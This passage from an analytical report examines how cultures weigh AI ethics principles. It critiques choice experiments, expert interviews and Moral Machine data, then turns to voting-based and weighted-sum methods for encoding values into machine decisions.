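| Non-maleficence | 60 | 0.144 | 0.361 | 0.039 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 0.124 | 0.197 | 0.088 |
| Dignity | 13 | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.041 |
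| Beneficence | 41 | 0.076 | 0.167 | 0.016 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 0.049 | 0.096 | −0.053 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 0 | −0.038 | 0.010 |

The country columns come from a second version of the model, so solidarity isn't exactly zero in them. Germans didn't differ significantly from the average on any principle, and Americans differed only in giving more weight to trust. Most of the variation between countries therefore comes from Australia and China.

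The Chinese column probably contains a mistake. Carroll and colleagues report each country's coefficient and its departure from the baseline. Subtracting the departure from the coefficient gives the same baseline for Germany and Australia (0.237 for privacy), but not for China. In all 11 rows, the Chinese coefficient equals the German coefficient plus the Chinese departure, to within rounding, which looks like a spreadsheet error. Computed like the others, the Chinese coefficient would be 0.084 for privacy and 0.008 for non-maleficence. The choice probability for privacy would still be about 52%, and fairness and transparency would still be the two principles that Chinese participants valued most, so the main result holds.

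Small coefficients can reflect inconsistent choices as well as weak concern. If people in one country choose more carelessly, all their coefficients shrink toward zero, because the estimates depend on both how strong preferences are and how consistently people choose. Carroll and colleagues' test shows that the countries differ in preference, consistency or both, but not which. Carelessness alone, however, should shrink every coefficient by the same proportion. The Chinese coefficient for privacy is about a fifth of the Australian one, while the coefficient for fairness is more than half, whichever version of the Chinese figures one uses. Some of the gap therefore looks like a difference in priorities.

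What the AI was used for mattered about as much as the country. Non-maleficence gained 0.150 when the system gave medical help, while privacy lost 0.153 among the Chinese participants. For bank loans, fairness became the most valued principle. Knowing only that a user was Chinese, or only that the system worked in a hospital, would help a developer predict the user's priorities only a little, and by about the same amount.

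Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four classes by their pattern of choices, ignoring nationality. The largest class, with 47% of participants, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, which raised the probability of a choice only from 50% to 52.5% (a coefficient of 0.10). They call this class "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave ethics to regulators. Another 32% valued nearly everything moderately. Privacy outweighed all else for 13%, raising the probability to 83% (a coefficient of 1.57), and non-maleficence did for the remaining 8% (2.08). The classes differed far more than the countries did, but nationality still affected the odds of belonging to a class. Other things being equal, the estimates put roughly 64% of the Chinese participants in the disengaged class, against 35% of the Australians.

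The suggestion about regulators goes beyond the data, since nobody asked these participants about regulation. A person who clicks through a paid survey without reading it would also show no preferences, and the only attention check came at the start. Responsibility slightly affected this class's choices, which suggests that some of its members were paying attention but doesn't show how many.

The model also fits the data poorly. McFadden's rho-squared, which is 0 for a model no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one, is 0.027 for the basic version, 0.046 for the version with countries and uses, and 0.073 for the version with four classes. The version with countries and uses typically gave the option a participant picked a probability of about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A model like this can detect average differences, but it is nearly useless for predicting what one person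 will choose.

The samples don't match either. The Chinese participants were 32.5 years old on average and the Americans 42. The Chinese participants came from one online panel, Credamo, and everyone else from another, Prolific, so any difference between China and the other countries could be due to the panels.

### The translation problem inside the experiment

Comparing priorities across cultures requires assuming that the labels mean the same thing to everyone. Carroll and colleagues checked their Chinese and German translations by having a second translator put them back into English and comparing the result with the original. Still, their Chinese heading for non-maleficence, 无恶意, means "no malice", while the German heading, "kein Schaden", means "no harm". In all three languages, the bullet points below the heading described a system that would avoid even unintentional harm. But a Chinese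 participant who went by the heading alone was deciding how much to value a machine without ill will, which is a much weaker requirement. That may be part of the reason non-maleficence did so badly in China.

Beneficence was also hard to translate. The German translation was "Gemeinwohl", the common good, and the Chinese was 仁爱, a word for benevolence that contains the character for *ren*, the Confucian virtue of humaneness. German participants might have thought of public welfare, and Chinese participants of a kind disposition. The dictionary translation of "privacy" is fine, but people may expect the word to cover different things. If privacy in China mainly means protection from companies, as Fung and Etienne say of the guidelines, then the word covered less for Chinese participants than for Australians. Chinese participants could have valued privacy less for that reason, even if they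 minded surveillance just as much.

### What 14 experts mean by the same words

For *Lost in Translation*, researchers asked people in video interviews to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context". They identified 62 people who knew both AI and a particular cultural setting well, and interviewed 14 from 10 countries: three from Bangladesh, two each from New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each from Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

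Participants often described privacy as something that a family or community holds together. One contrasted the Western focus on the individual with Māori extended families, who "talk about us, rather than I", and there was also a complaint that privacy law recognises only individuals. Participants associated transparency more with trust than with technical disclosure. In one example, farmers become uneasy about sharing their data when nobody can tell them how an AI system predicts rain. On fairness, a participant said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". By that standard, a system that treats all its users equally would still be unfair if it required a smartphone and a fast connection that some people lack. Several participants thought bias included the imposition of Western standards as well as flaws in the data. The Ghanaian participant gave the example of online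 platforms that apply their own rules about nudity in countries with different customs and laws.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence of different meanings than others. Jobin and colleagues' scheme already includes access to AI under justice and fairness, so that participant was stressing one part of a familiar idea. Farmers anywhere might want to know where a forecast comes from. Collective privacy is the strongest example because it changes who has to consent. If privacy belongs to a family, one member can't consent alone to sharing her genetic data, which also contains information about her relatives.

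The study's design leans toward finding cultural differences. A person asked to define fairness "based on your cultural context" will look for something distinctive in that context, and with only one American and one French participant, there was hardly anyone to compare the others with. Experts in this field also know the academic criticism of Western AI ethics and may have repeated it. The paper attributes both the remark about Māori families and the complaint about privacy law to participant P9, listed as an academic from Bangladesh, while the two participants from New Zealand have other numbers. This is probably a clerical error, but it matters in a study that links views to participants' cultures. The researchers say their findings are situated interpretations and do not represent whole cultures.

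### What three traditions would ask of a machine

Another way to look for different meanings is to start from moral traditions that predate AI guidelines. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) reports the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's warning that if Western ethics sets the standard, other traditions have a place in the discussion only to the extent that they fit it. Comparing these traditions with individual rights is still useful because much of the debate starts there, as long as the comparison doesn't treat rights as a neutral standard.

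In Confucian role ethics, people's duties depend on their roles in relationships, such as parent, child, ruler or friend. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, a governor boasts about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that this is what uprightness means. The story suggests that what the hospital assistant may reveal depends on who is asking. On this view, a son has a claim to hear about his mother because he is her son, whereas on an individual-rights view he has none until she consents. Fung and Etienne describe a modern parallel, in which Chinese parents routinely look at their children's personal information to guide and protect them.

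But the sheep story fits awkwardly with their larger argument, which connects Chinese acceptance of state access to data with Confucian respect for the heads of state and family. In the story, Confucius takes the family's side against the governor, so a programmer could cite the same tradition to justify either granting or denying the state access to family data.

Ubuntu, an ethical idea from southern Africa, is often summed up in a proverb: a person is a person through other people. Molotokienė (2026), in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence*, describes the person in this view as social and always developing, with a character that grows through relationships, and sees a similarity to Confucian thought. If that is right, we need to ask how an AI system affects the ties between people as well as whether it respects each user. Suppose a group of lonely pensioners like a companion chatbot,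 have all agreed to use it, and have their data kept private. If their neighbours stop visiting because the chatbot now keeps them company, Ubuntu gives a reason to object, even though a review based on individual rights would probably find nothing wrong.

Buddhist ethics starts from suffering, and its first precept, against killing, protects animals as well as people. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) quotes two demands from an essay in *MIT Technology Review*: any ethical use of AI must try to reduce pain and suffering, and anyone who wants to use a system must show that it does no harm. The second demand differs more from an individual-rights reading, under which a company may usually go ahead until someone shows that it has violated a right. Regulators already expect drug makers to prove that a medicine is safe, so the demand isn't uniquely Buddhist. Taken literally,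 it would rule out almost every AI system, because hardly any can be shown to do no harm.

Buddhists can also defend privacy without appealing to rights, by arguing that exposure makes people suffer. The two traditions then make the same demand for different reasons. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) argues that countries can agree on practical norms in this way, and cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a precedent. For a machine, a difference in reasons alone would usually be harmless, but it would begin to matter in cases the agreement didn't foresee. For example, if a hospital employee reads a patient's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and is never found out, he has violated the patient's right to privacy, but it is less clear that he has caused any suffering.

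None of this shows what people who grew up with these traditions think today. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) treats formal moral frameworks as only one part of a culture's "living system of ethics", next to politics, history, law, custom and personal experience. The problem is most obvious for Ubuntu, which has no canonical scripture and reaches AI ethics mostly through modern academic writing. Molotokienė criticises treating a culture as a fixed essence that all its members share, and would rather study how people use and reinterpret its ideas. But her own contrast between Western and Eastern mindsets comes close to treating cultures that way.

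The choice experiment is a small test of predictions based on texts. The Chinese committee put "harmony and friendship" first among its principles, and a reader of Confucius would expect Chinese users to care about social cohesion. But Chinese participants ranked Carroll and colleagues' solidarity label, which represented social cohesion, near the bottom, much as everyone else did. An engineer who weighted values according to the *Analects* would have misjudged this group. The participants were mostly young people on an online panel, so older or rural Chinese people might have chosen differently.

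### How to tell a priority from a meaning

Cultures can understand a principle differently and still share part of its meaning. Molotokienė draws on Aristotle's observation that some words have several meanings that all refer to one central thing. Food is called healthy because it produces health, and a complexion because it is a sign of health. Fairness may work the same way, with equal treatment, access and harmony between groups as related meanings. That would explain how people from different cultures can argue about fairness and still understand each other. She thinks they need practical wisdom to decide which meaning fits a given case. That may be good advice for a committee, but someone has to make the choice for a machine in advance, or at least give it a procedure for choosing.

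A study could test whether cultures give a principle different weight or understand it differently by asking about specific acts instead of the principle's name. It might tell people in several countries that a clinic's AI assistant showed a woman's test result to her son, then ask whether this breached her privacy and how bad it was. Groups that agree on whether it was a breach but differ on how bad it was have different priorities. However, some people may say an act wasn't a breach only because they approve of it.

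Varying who receives the information would help show whether people care less about privacy or draw its boundary in a different place. Suppose a clinic shows a patient's test result to her son, her employer, an insurance company and the police. People who care less about privacy should object less to all four disclosures, while people who draw the boundary differently should object less to some and as strongly as anyone to the others. The experiment with 829 users recorded only trade-offs between labels, and the 14 interviews recorded only definitions, so neither can show such a pattern.

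The evidence on privacy in China is mixed. Fung and Etienne report that many observers consider Chinese rules on personal data the most comprehensive in Asia, and that these rules bind companies strictly but leave the state free. That fits a different boundary for privacy better than general indifference to it. But Carroll and colleagues' participants judged AI systems for medicine, loans and teaching, labelled with promises to keep user data secure, and the Chinese group still gave privacy little weight. That fits privacy being a lower priority. Both explanations could be true, since officials write the laws, while the choices came from a few hundred people on a survey panel. A fairly cheap survey could test this by asking the same people about the son, the employer, the insurer and the police.

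## Can answers to moral dilemmas be turned into rules for a machine?

One very large survey has already asked people about specific acts rather than the names of principles, though it concerns car crashes rather than medical secrets. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes had failed and somebody had to die. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Several of these researchers also worked on programs that use the answers to predict people's judgments or to choose whom to save, so we can trace each step from a moral survey to a machine's decision.

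### What the Moral Machine measured

Each dilemma showed two possible outcomes of the same crash, in which the car killed different groups of one to five characters. The characters came in 20 types, including a girl, an elderly man, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each factor. The site also varied whether the car would have to swerve, whether a group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, which makes nine factors in all.

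To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each one. For age, this is the probability that players spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an elderly one, averaged over everything else that the site varied. Because the site shuffled the other features at random, they cancel out on average. The effect for age was 0.49. If p is the probability that players spare the young when they face the elderly, then players spare the elderly with probability 1 − p, since one side must die. So:

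p − (1 − p) = 0.49, which gives p = 0.745

Players spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%. These percentages don't show whether three quarters of the players always saved the young or every player did so three times out of four.

Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally and, less strongly, women, fit people and people of high status. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion had little influence. None changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1 or reversed a preference.

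### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 players. They rescaled the nine effects measured in each country so that each effect varied equally across countries, then had a computer repeatedly merge the most similar countries or groups of countries. This produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster combines Japan and Taiwan with mainly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence.

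Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young than players elsewhere, and those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. The preference for high status followed the same pattern. Southern players also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about as strong in all three clusters. The same clusters appeared among players who looked only at the pictures, so differences in wording between languages probably don't explain the clusters.

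Rescaling makes the clusters look further apart than they are, because it shows how a country compares with others and hides what its people chose. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, rechecked the data and found that in all 130 countries, players on average favoured the larger group, the young and people of high status. Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, but its effect of 0.374 still means Japanese players saved the larger group about 69% of the time. The preference for women held in nearly all countries. Most preferences therefore differ between countries in strength and seldom in direction.

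A scale can exaggerate the difference between countries, as it does for the United States and China. Ng and Kasneci score countries from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. On sparing the young, the United States scores 0.63 and China 0.10, but Americans saved the young about 74% of the time and Chinese players about 67%. These percentages are estimated by converting the scores back to effects. A score of 1 corresponds to an effect of 0.585. A score of 0 must correspond to about 0.32, because extending the top of the scale to Guernsey's 0.642 would lower Mexico's score of 0.68, the largest of their four, by 0.12. That puts the American effect near 0.49 and the Chinese effect near 0.35.

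Awad and colleagues compared how far each country's choices in the game differed from those of the United States with its cultural distance from the United States, which other researchers had computed from the World Values Survey. Across 72 countries the rank correlation was 0.49. Players in countries that resemble the United States in the survey tended to make choices similar to Americans', but this leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. Players in more individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young. Those in more unequal countries more strongly favoured saving people of high status, and those in richer countries were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. As with attitudes toward AI, it is difficult to separate culture from income and institutions.

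### Who played, and what they could not choose

The players were volunteers who had found a popular website, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries' populations. The best evidence that this did little to distort the results comes from two critics, Bigman and Gray. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they put simpler versions of the questions to roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between two groups, the results closely matched the worldwide ones. This is reassuring for two rich English-speaking countries but not for Pakistan, where the people who play English or Arabic web games may be less typical of the population.

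Some countries also had very few players. If 101 people finish one session each, they answer about 200 dilemmas about age, and an effect computed from 200 answers has a margin of error of about ±0.12. The effects for all countries range only from 0.32 to 0.585, a spread of about 0.27, so a country with few players could land in the wrong cluster by chance.

Bigman and Gray object mainly to the Moral Machine's forced choices, which gave people who think a car should ignore gender no way to say so. The researchers gave about half of their 2,352 participants the forced choice and the others a third option, to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option took it. Even between children and elderly people, about 80% of those who had the third option chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular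 answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third, equal treatment, did not. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in a second study, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. The reply also uses unpublished data from 585,531 players who, after their session, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for legal crossing stayed strong, while for gender and fitness the most common answer was equality. The one clear conflict was over social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas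 but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear, because each one started at a position estimated from the player's own earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Still, the two teams largely agree about gender, fitness and status, and disagree mainly about age. If 80% of players had picked at random between young and old while the other 20% always saved the young, the effect would have been 0.20, well short of the actual 0.49. So many people probably lean toward the child if they have to choose, yet would rather the car had no such instruction. Anyone who wants a machine to follow a culture's values would need to know whether the wish for equal treatment varies between cultures as much as the forced choices do, but Bigman and Gray studied only Americans and Britons.

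The dilemmas also left out much of what makes a real crash difficult. Players knew for certain who each character was and who would die. A real car's sensors might detect a shape that has a 70% chance of being a child, and swerving might injure people instead of killing them. Awad and colleagues call their assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. An engineer could multiply the value of saving a child by 70%, but the players never said whether they would accept that gamble.

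### From a preference to a rule

In 2017 a German government commission published the first official rules for such choices, and they only partly match people's preferences. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the players did. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, whereas German players, like those in the other 129 countries, on average favoured the young. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses children special protection will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they don't conclude that the commission should defer to public preferences.

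*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the project did not stay descriptive. Awad had called its original purpose purely descriptive, but he and two co-authors also helped to write a proposal for automating decisions with the data. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual reality with written surveys, argues that such experiments can inform debate, show where intuitions conflict with moral theory or regulation, and supply initial numbers for formal models, but are not meant as a blueprint for cars. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach, favoured by some scholars, that combines the intuitions of ordinary people with expert judgment. Under that approach, the players' preference for sparing children would count as evidence, but a commission could overrule it.

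### A vote among 1.3 million simulated players

The proposal to automate decisions came from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that because even ethicists can't agree on the right principles, a machine can use the combined opinions of society instead. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The data here are 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine players.
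2. A program builds a model of each player. It describes an outcome x with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, elderly men or dogs are in the group and whether they are crossing legally. Each player has a set of weights, β, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum β·x. The probability that the player prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A difference in score of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 0.64 gives about 74%. The program picks the weights that make the player's actual answers most likely.
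3. The program averages the weights of all the players.
4. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The winner of an election with several candidates can depend on the voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the rule hardly matters once a single set of weights represents everybody. The highest-scoring outcome then wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. This makes the last step fast enough for a car. But the proof applies only after people's weights have been averaged, and averaging is already a way of combining the views of people who disagree. If two players each give the young an advantage of 0.2 and a third gives the elderly an advantage of 1, the average favours the elderly, even though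 most of the players favour the young.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the average weights picked the same winner as a slower vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. So averaging changes few results, but the test didn't measure whether the models match the real players. The program had to learn 23 weights for each player from only about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time. With more than a million voters, many of the errors should cancel out, as Noothigattu and colleagues argue, unless the errors are all in the same direction.

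The vote is a last resort for when the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. In Germany, the commission's rule would have to come before the vote. To obey that rule, the program would have to merge all the human types into a single count of people. Deleting one weight wouldn't be enough, because most of the 23 numbers are counts of characters by age, sex, build or occupation.

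### Inferring a group's norm from a few answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to learn more from the same few answers. The model first uses a table of ones and zeros to translate characters into abstract features, so an elderly woman counts once as female and once as old. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of everyone it saves. The model then converts the values of the two outcomes into a probability of swerving, using the same formula as the choice experiment with 829 users.

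Kim and colleagues then assume that the weights of a group's members are scattered in a bell curve around the group's average weights, which they call the group norm, and they estimate the individuals and the norm together. The estimate for a player who has answered only 13 dilemmas starts at the norm and moves away as far as her own answers justify. The model also uses links between weights. If people who care about infants usually care about pregnant women too, an answer about one is evidence about the other. Because the model estimates how widely members differ, it can help distinguish a country where three quarters of people always save the young from one where everybody does so three times out of four.

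Kim and colleagues illustrated their model by estimating the norm of 99 Danes from 1,287 answers. For a larger test, they drew on 10,000 players, fitted the model to the first eight answers of each player in a sample, and used it to predict the other five. The model was more accurate than three simpler ones, one that ignored the group and two that ignored differences between individuals. But they picked the players at random from the whole website and treated each sample as one group. The test therefore supports using other people's answers to learn about one person, but it doesn't show that a country is the right group to learn from.

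Both methods add up separate weights, and people don't always judge that way. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) found dilemmas in which players overwhelmingly saved a human while an additive model predicted the opposite. An additive model can make this mistake because it lets enough dogs outweigh a person. With six extra principles, the model predicted 77.1% of choices correctly, almost as many as a neural network.

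### One dilemma in two countries

Suppose that a car must kill either one child or one elderly person, and nothing else distinguishes them. The voting system as built gives the same answer in the United States and China because it averages players from everywhere. An engineer could instead average each country's players separately. Assume for simplicity that everyone in a country has the same weights, chosen to match the 74% and 67% estimated above. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the child's advantage is ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, in the United States and ln(0.67/0.33), or 0.71, in China. Cars in both countries would spare the child every time, so the difference between 74% and 67% would have no effect on their choices.

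Adding a second elderly person lowers the child's advantage to 0.15 in the United States and −0.19 in China, if saving one elderly person is worth 0.9 in both countries. The 0.9 is an invented figure.

| The car must choose between | Country | Predicted share who would spare the child | Result of the country's own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child and one elderly person | United States | 74% | Spare the child |
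| One child and one elderly person | China | 67% | Spare the child |
| One child and two elderly people | United States | 54% | Spare the child |
| One child and two elderly people | China | 45% | Spare the elderly people |

Differences in strength seem harmless when each factor is considered alone, but they can lead to opposite acts when two factors conflict. In the second dilemma, each car would also act against the judgment of nearly half the people in its country. The percentages come from the model of Kim and colleagues, which does not choose an act. Kim and colleagues do not address how to combine people's judgments, and they call the method of Noothigattu and colleagues a natural complement to their own.

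### How language models answer

Language models can answer such dilemmas without anyone building a voting system. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models. They measured how far each model's preferences on six factors were from those of human players, on a scale from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, a score equivalent to being off by about 25 percentage points on each factor. GPT-4o mini was furthest from human preferences, mainly because it tended to choose the same side nearly every time where people were divided. The best model scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, but models did not generally do better in more widely spoken languages.

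Ng and Kasneci replaced the crashes with decisions about whom a robot should help first, such as five failing students or two. They tested four models in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, and checked whether a model's preferences were stronger in the countries where Moral Machine players' preferences were stronger. Scores could range from −1, if the model always showed the opposite pattern, to 1, if it always showed the same pattern. The average was 0.086, so the models' answers hardly followed the differences between countries. In about half of the tests, a model gave the same answer all 100 times. Naming the country in the prompt made no difference on average. Adding examples of local tendencies raised the score to 0.319, but those examples partly revealed the answer.

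These models are old by now, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the same pattern, citing earlier studies in which larger models closely match average human preferences but exaggerate them until they are almost all-or-nothing. Matching the average is also a weak test of cultural alignment. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures each model's distance from the worldwide human results, so a model could score perfectly while ignoring every difference between countries.

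### What a working method would still need

The Moral Machine programs clearly supply two of the five parts of an operational framework. They represent values as weights on features that a computer can count, and Noothigattu and colleagues add a decision rule that handles disagreement between people by averaging, though some may object to that method. The evidence is plentiful, but it comes from volunteers and concerns one rare kind of event.

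Grounding is mostly absent, which is easy to miss because the dilemmas are about car crashes. Players can see in a picture who is a child or a pedestrian, so nobody had to work out how far an act realises a value such as fairness or respect for elders. A Japanese player who saves an old man may do so out of respect for his age or because she thinks age shouldn't count. She gives the same answer either way, but the two reasons could lead to different acts outside a car crash. The weights therefore don't help the hospital assistant decide what to tell a patient's son. An engineer could run a similar experiment on sharing test results, varying who asks, how bad the news is and what the patient has said, but she would have to choose the features herself and start again for each new kind of decision.

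Neither team asked people whether they would accept the decisions of a car running its program. The closest test is a third study by Bigman and Gray, in which 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on age, gender and status, as the voting system's do, and about 90% of participants rejected it.

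## Can cultural values be written down in a form a machine can compute with?

A picture can't show whether a message to a patient's son respects her privacy, so the hospital assistant needs the grounding that the Moral Machine programs could do without. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs or people act in a shared setting, have tried to supply this grounding by hand. They write down how far each act realises each value, either as numbers or as conditions a computer can check.

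### Scores, weights and a total

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the clearest definitions. They start from a list of values, v₁ to vₘ. For each value, an alignment function A gives every option e a number, which is higher the more the option promotes that value. Together these functions make up the grounding function:

G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), …, Aₘ(e))

A person's value system is then a ranking of the options, and the usual way to compute it is a weighted sum:

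total(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

The weights w express how much each value matters to that person, and the decision rule picks the option with the highest total.

In this version of the hospital assistant example, the two values are family duty and privacy, and the two options are telling the family or telling only the patient. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Family duty | Privacy | Total with weights (0.6, 0.4) | Total with weights (0.4, 0.6) |
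|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the family | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Tell only the patient | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Tell the family, if privacy belongs to the household | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With weights of 0.6 for family duty and 0.4 for privacy, telling the family scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the assistant tells the family. If the weights are swapped, it tells only the patient. So far this works as hoped, since the assistant acts differently for people with different priorities.

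Now suppose that privacy belongs to the household, as some of the experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* described it. Telling the son keeps the news within the household, so the act scores 0.8 on privacy instead of 0.2. With the same weights of 0.4 and 0.6, its total rises from 0.48 to 0.84, and the assistant tells the family. Telling the family now scores highest if family duty has more than about 14% of the weight, compared with about 54% under the first meaning of privacy.

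A list of priorities therefore does not encode a culture. Two hospitals could use the same weights from an excellent survey and still need to do opposite things.

The weights also depend on the units of the scores, so calling one value "twice as important" as another has no meaning until those units are specified. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. But if an engineer measures fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores halve, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver takes the city route even though the weights haven't changed.

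Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that all the people concerned share one grounding function and differ only in how they combine the scores. They acknowledge that this need not be true, but think societies often agree on what a value means in a particular setting, such as autonomy or beneficence in medicine. That may hold among doctors trained in the same tradition, but it seems doubtful once the families of patients in Tokyo and Stanford are included.

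### Breaking fairness into things a machine can count

Osman and d'Inverno propose storing several meanings of a value side by side in a value taxonomy, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows that run from the general to the specific and never loop back. The top node is a label such as "fairness". The nodes below it are narrower labels, such as "balanced give and take" and "balanced division of labour". The bottom nodes, called property nodes, are conditions a computer can check, such as that every volunteer has done about the same number of tasks.

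Each node can also have an importance, which in Osman and d'Inverno's example runs from −1 (opposed) to 1. The importance of a general node must be an average of the importances below it, so nobody can rate fairness as vital while rating everything it consists of as unimportant. Each community has a copy of the diagram with its own importances. In the illustration based on the uHelp app, the community that supports older people gives 0 to both ways of measuring give and take and 0.9 to an even workload. The single mothers then see the idea of an even workload, like it, and adopt it alongside their own, with 0.8 for give and take and 0.7 for an even workload. A culture could have such a diagram too, though Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group would agree on one.

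To judge behaviour, they multiply the importance of each property by how far the behaviour satisfies it, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. If give and take has importance 1 and is half satisfied, and an even workload has importance 0.5 and is 90% satisfied, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. Because they divide by the number of properties and not by the total importance, even perfect behaviour would score only 0.75 here. The measure can compare two ways of running one community, but using it to rank different communities would be unwise.

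For the hospital, the taxonomy would let "privacy" branch into "the patient decides who knows" and "the news stays in the household", each with its own test. This handles the reversal in the worked example because the two hospitals now fall under different branches. Somebody still has to find out that the second branch exists, for example by talking to the people concerned, as the uHelp designers did.

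### Judging a rule by where it leads

A second line of work scores rules instead of single acts. In this research, a norm is usually a rule that an authority lays down, such as a tax rate, and not an expectation that people share. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, measured how well such a rule serves a value by how much it raises or lowers people's preference for the states of the world that follow. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, turned this into something one can simulate. A function f gives every state of the world a score from −1 to 1 on a value v, and the alignment of a set of rules N is the average score of the states in which the simulation ends:

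alignment(N, v) = E[f(final state under N)]

They tried it on a toy society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. The rules set the tax rates for five wealth groups, the share of the common fund that each group gets back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. They scored equality in each state as 1 − 2 × Gini, where the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality from 0 to 1. They scored fairness by the chance that an evader ends up in the poorest fifth, rescaled in the same way. A search program then looked for the rules with the highest alignment, running each candidate set 500 times for ten rounds.

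| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The two scores multiplied together | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Whichever average score is lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best rules for equality let most of the evaders become the richest members of society. The best rules for fairness make evaders poorer partly by taking wealth from the upper wealth groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and they also leave many honest taxpayers poor. The fairness score covers only evaders, so harm to honest taxpayers doesn't lower it. The result is nearly perfect by the definition of fairness the program was given, though few people would call it fair.

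The last two rows are ways of handling a conflict between values, and they lead to different tax recommendations. Choosing between them is itself a moral decision, and no survey of how much people care about equality and fairness would settle it.

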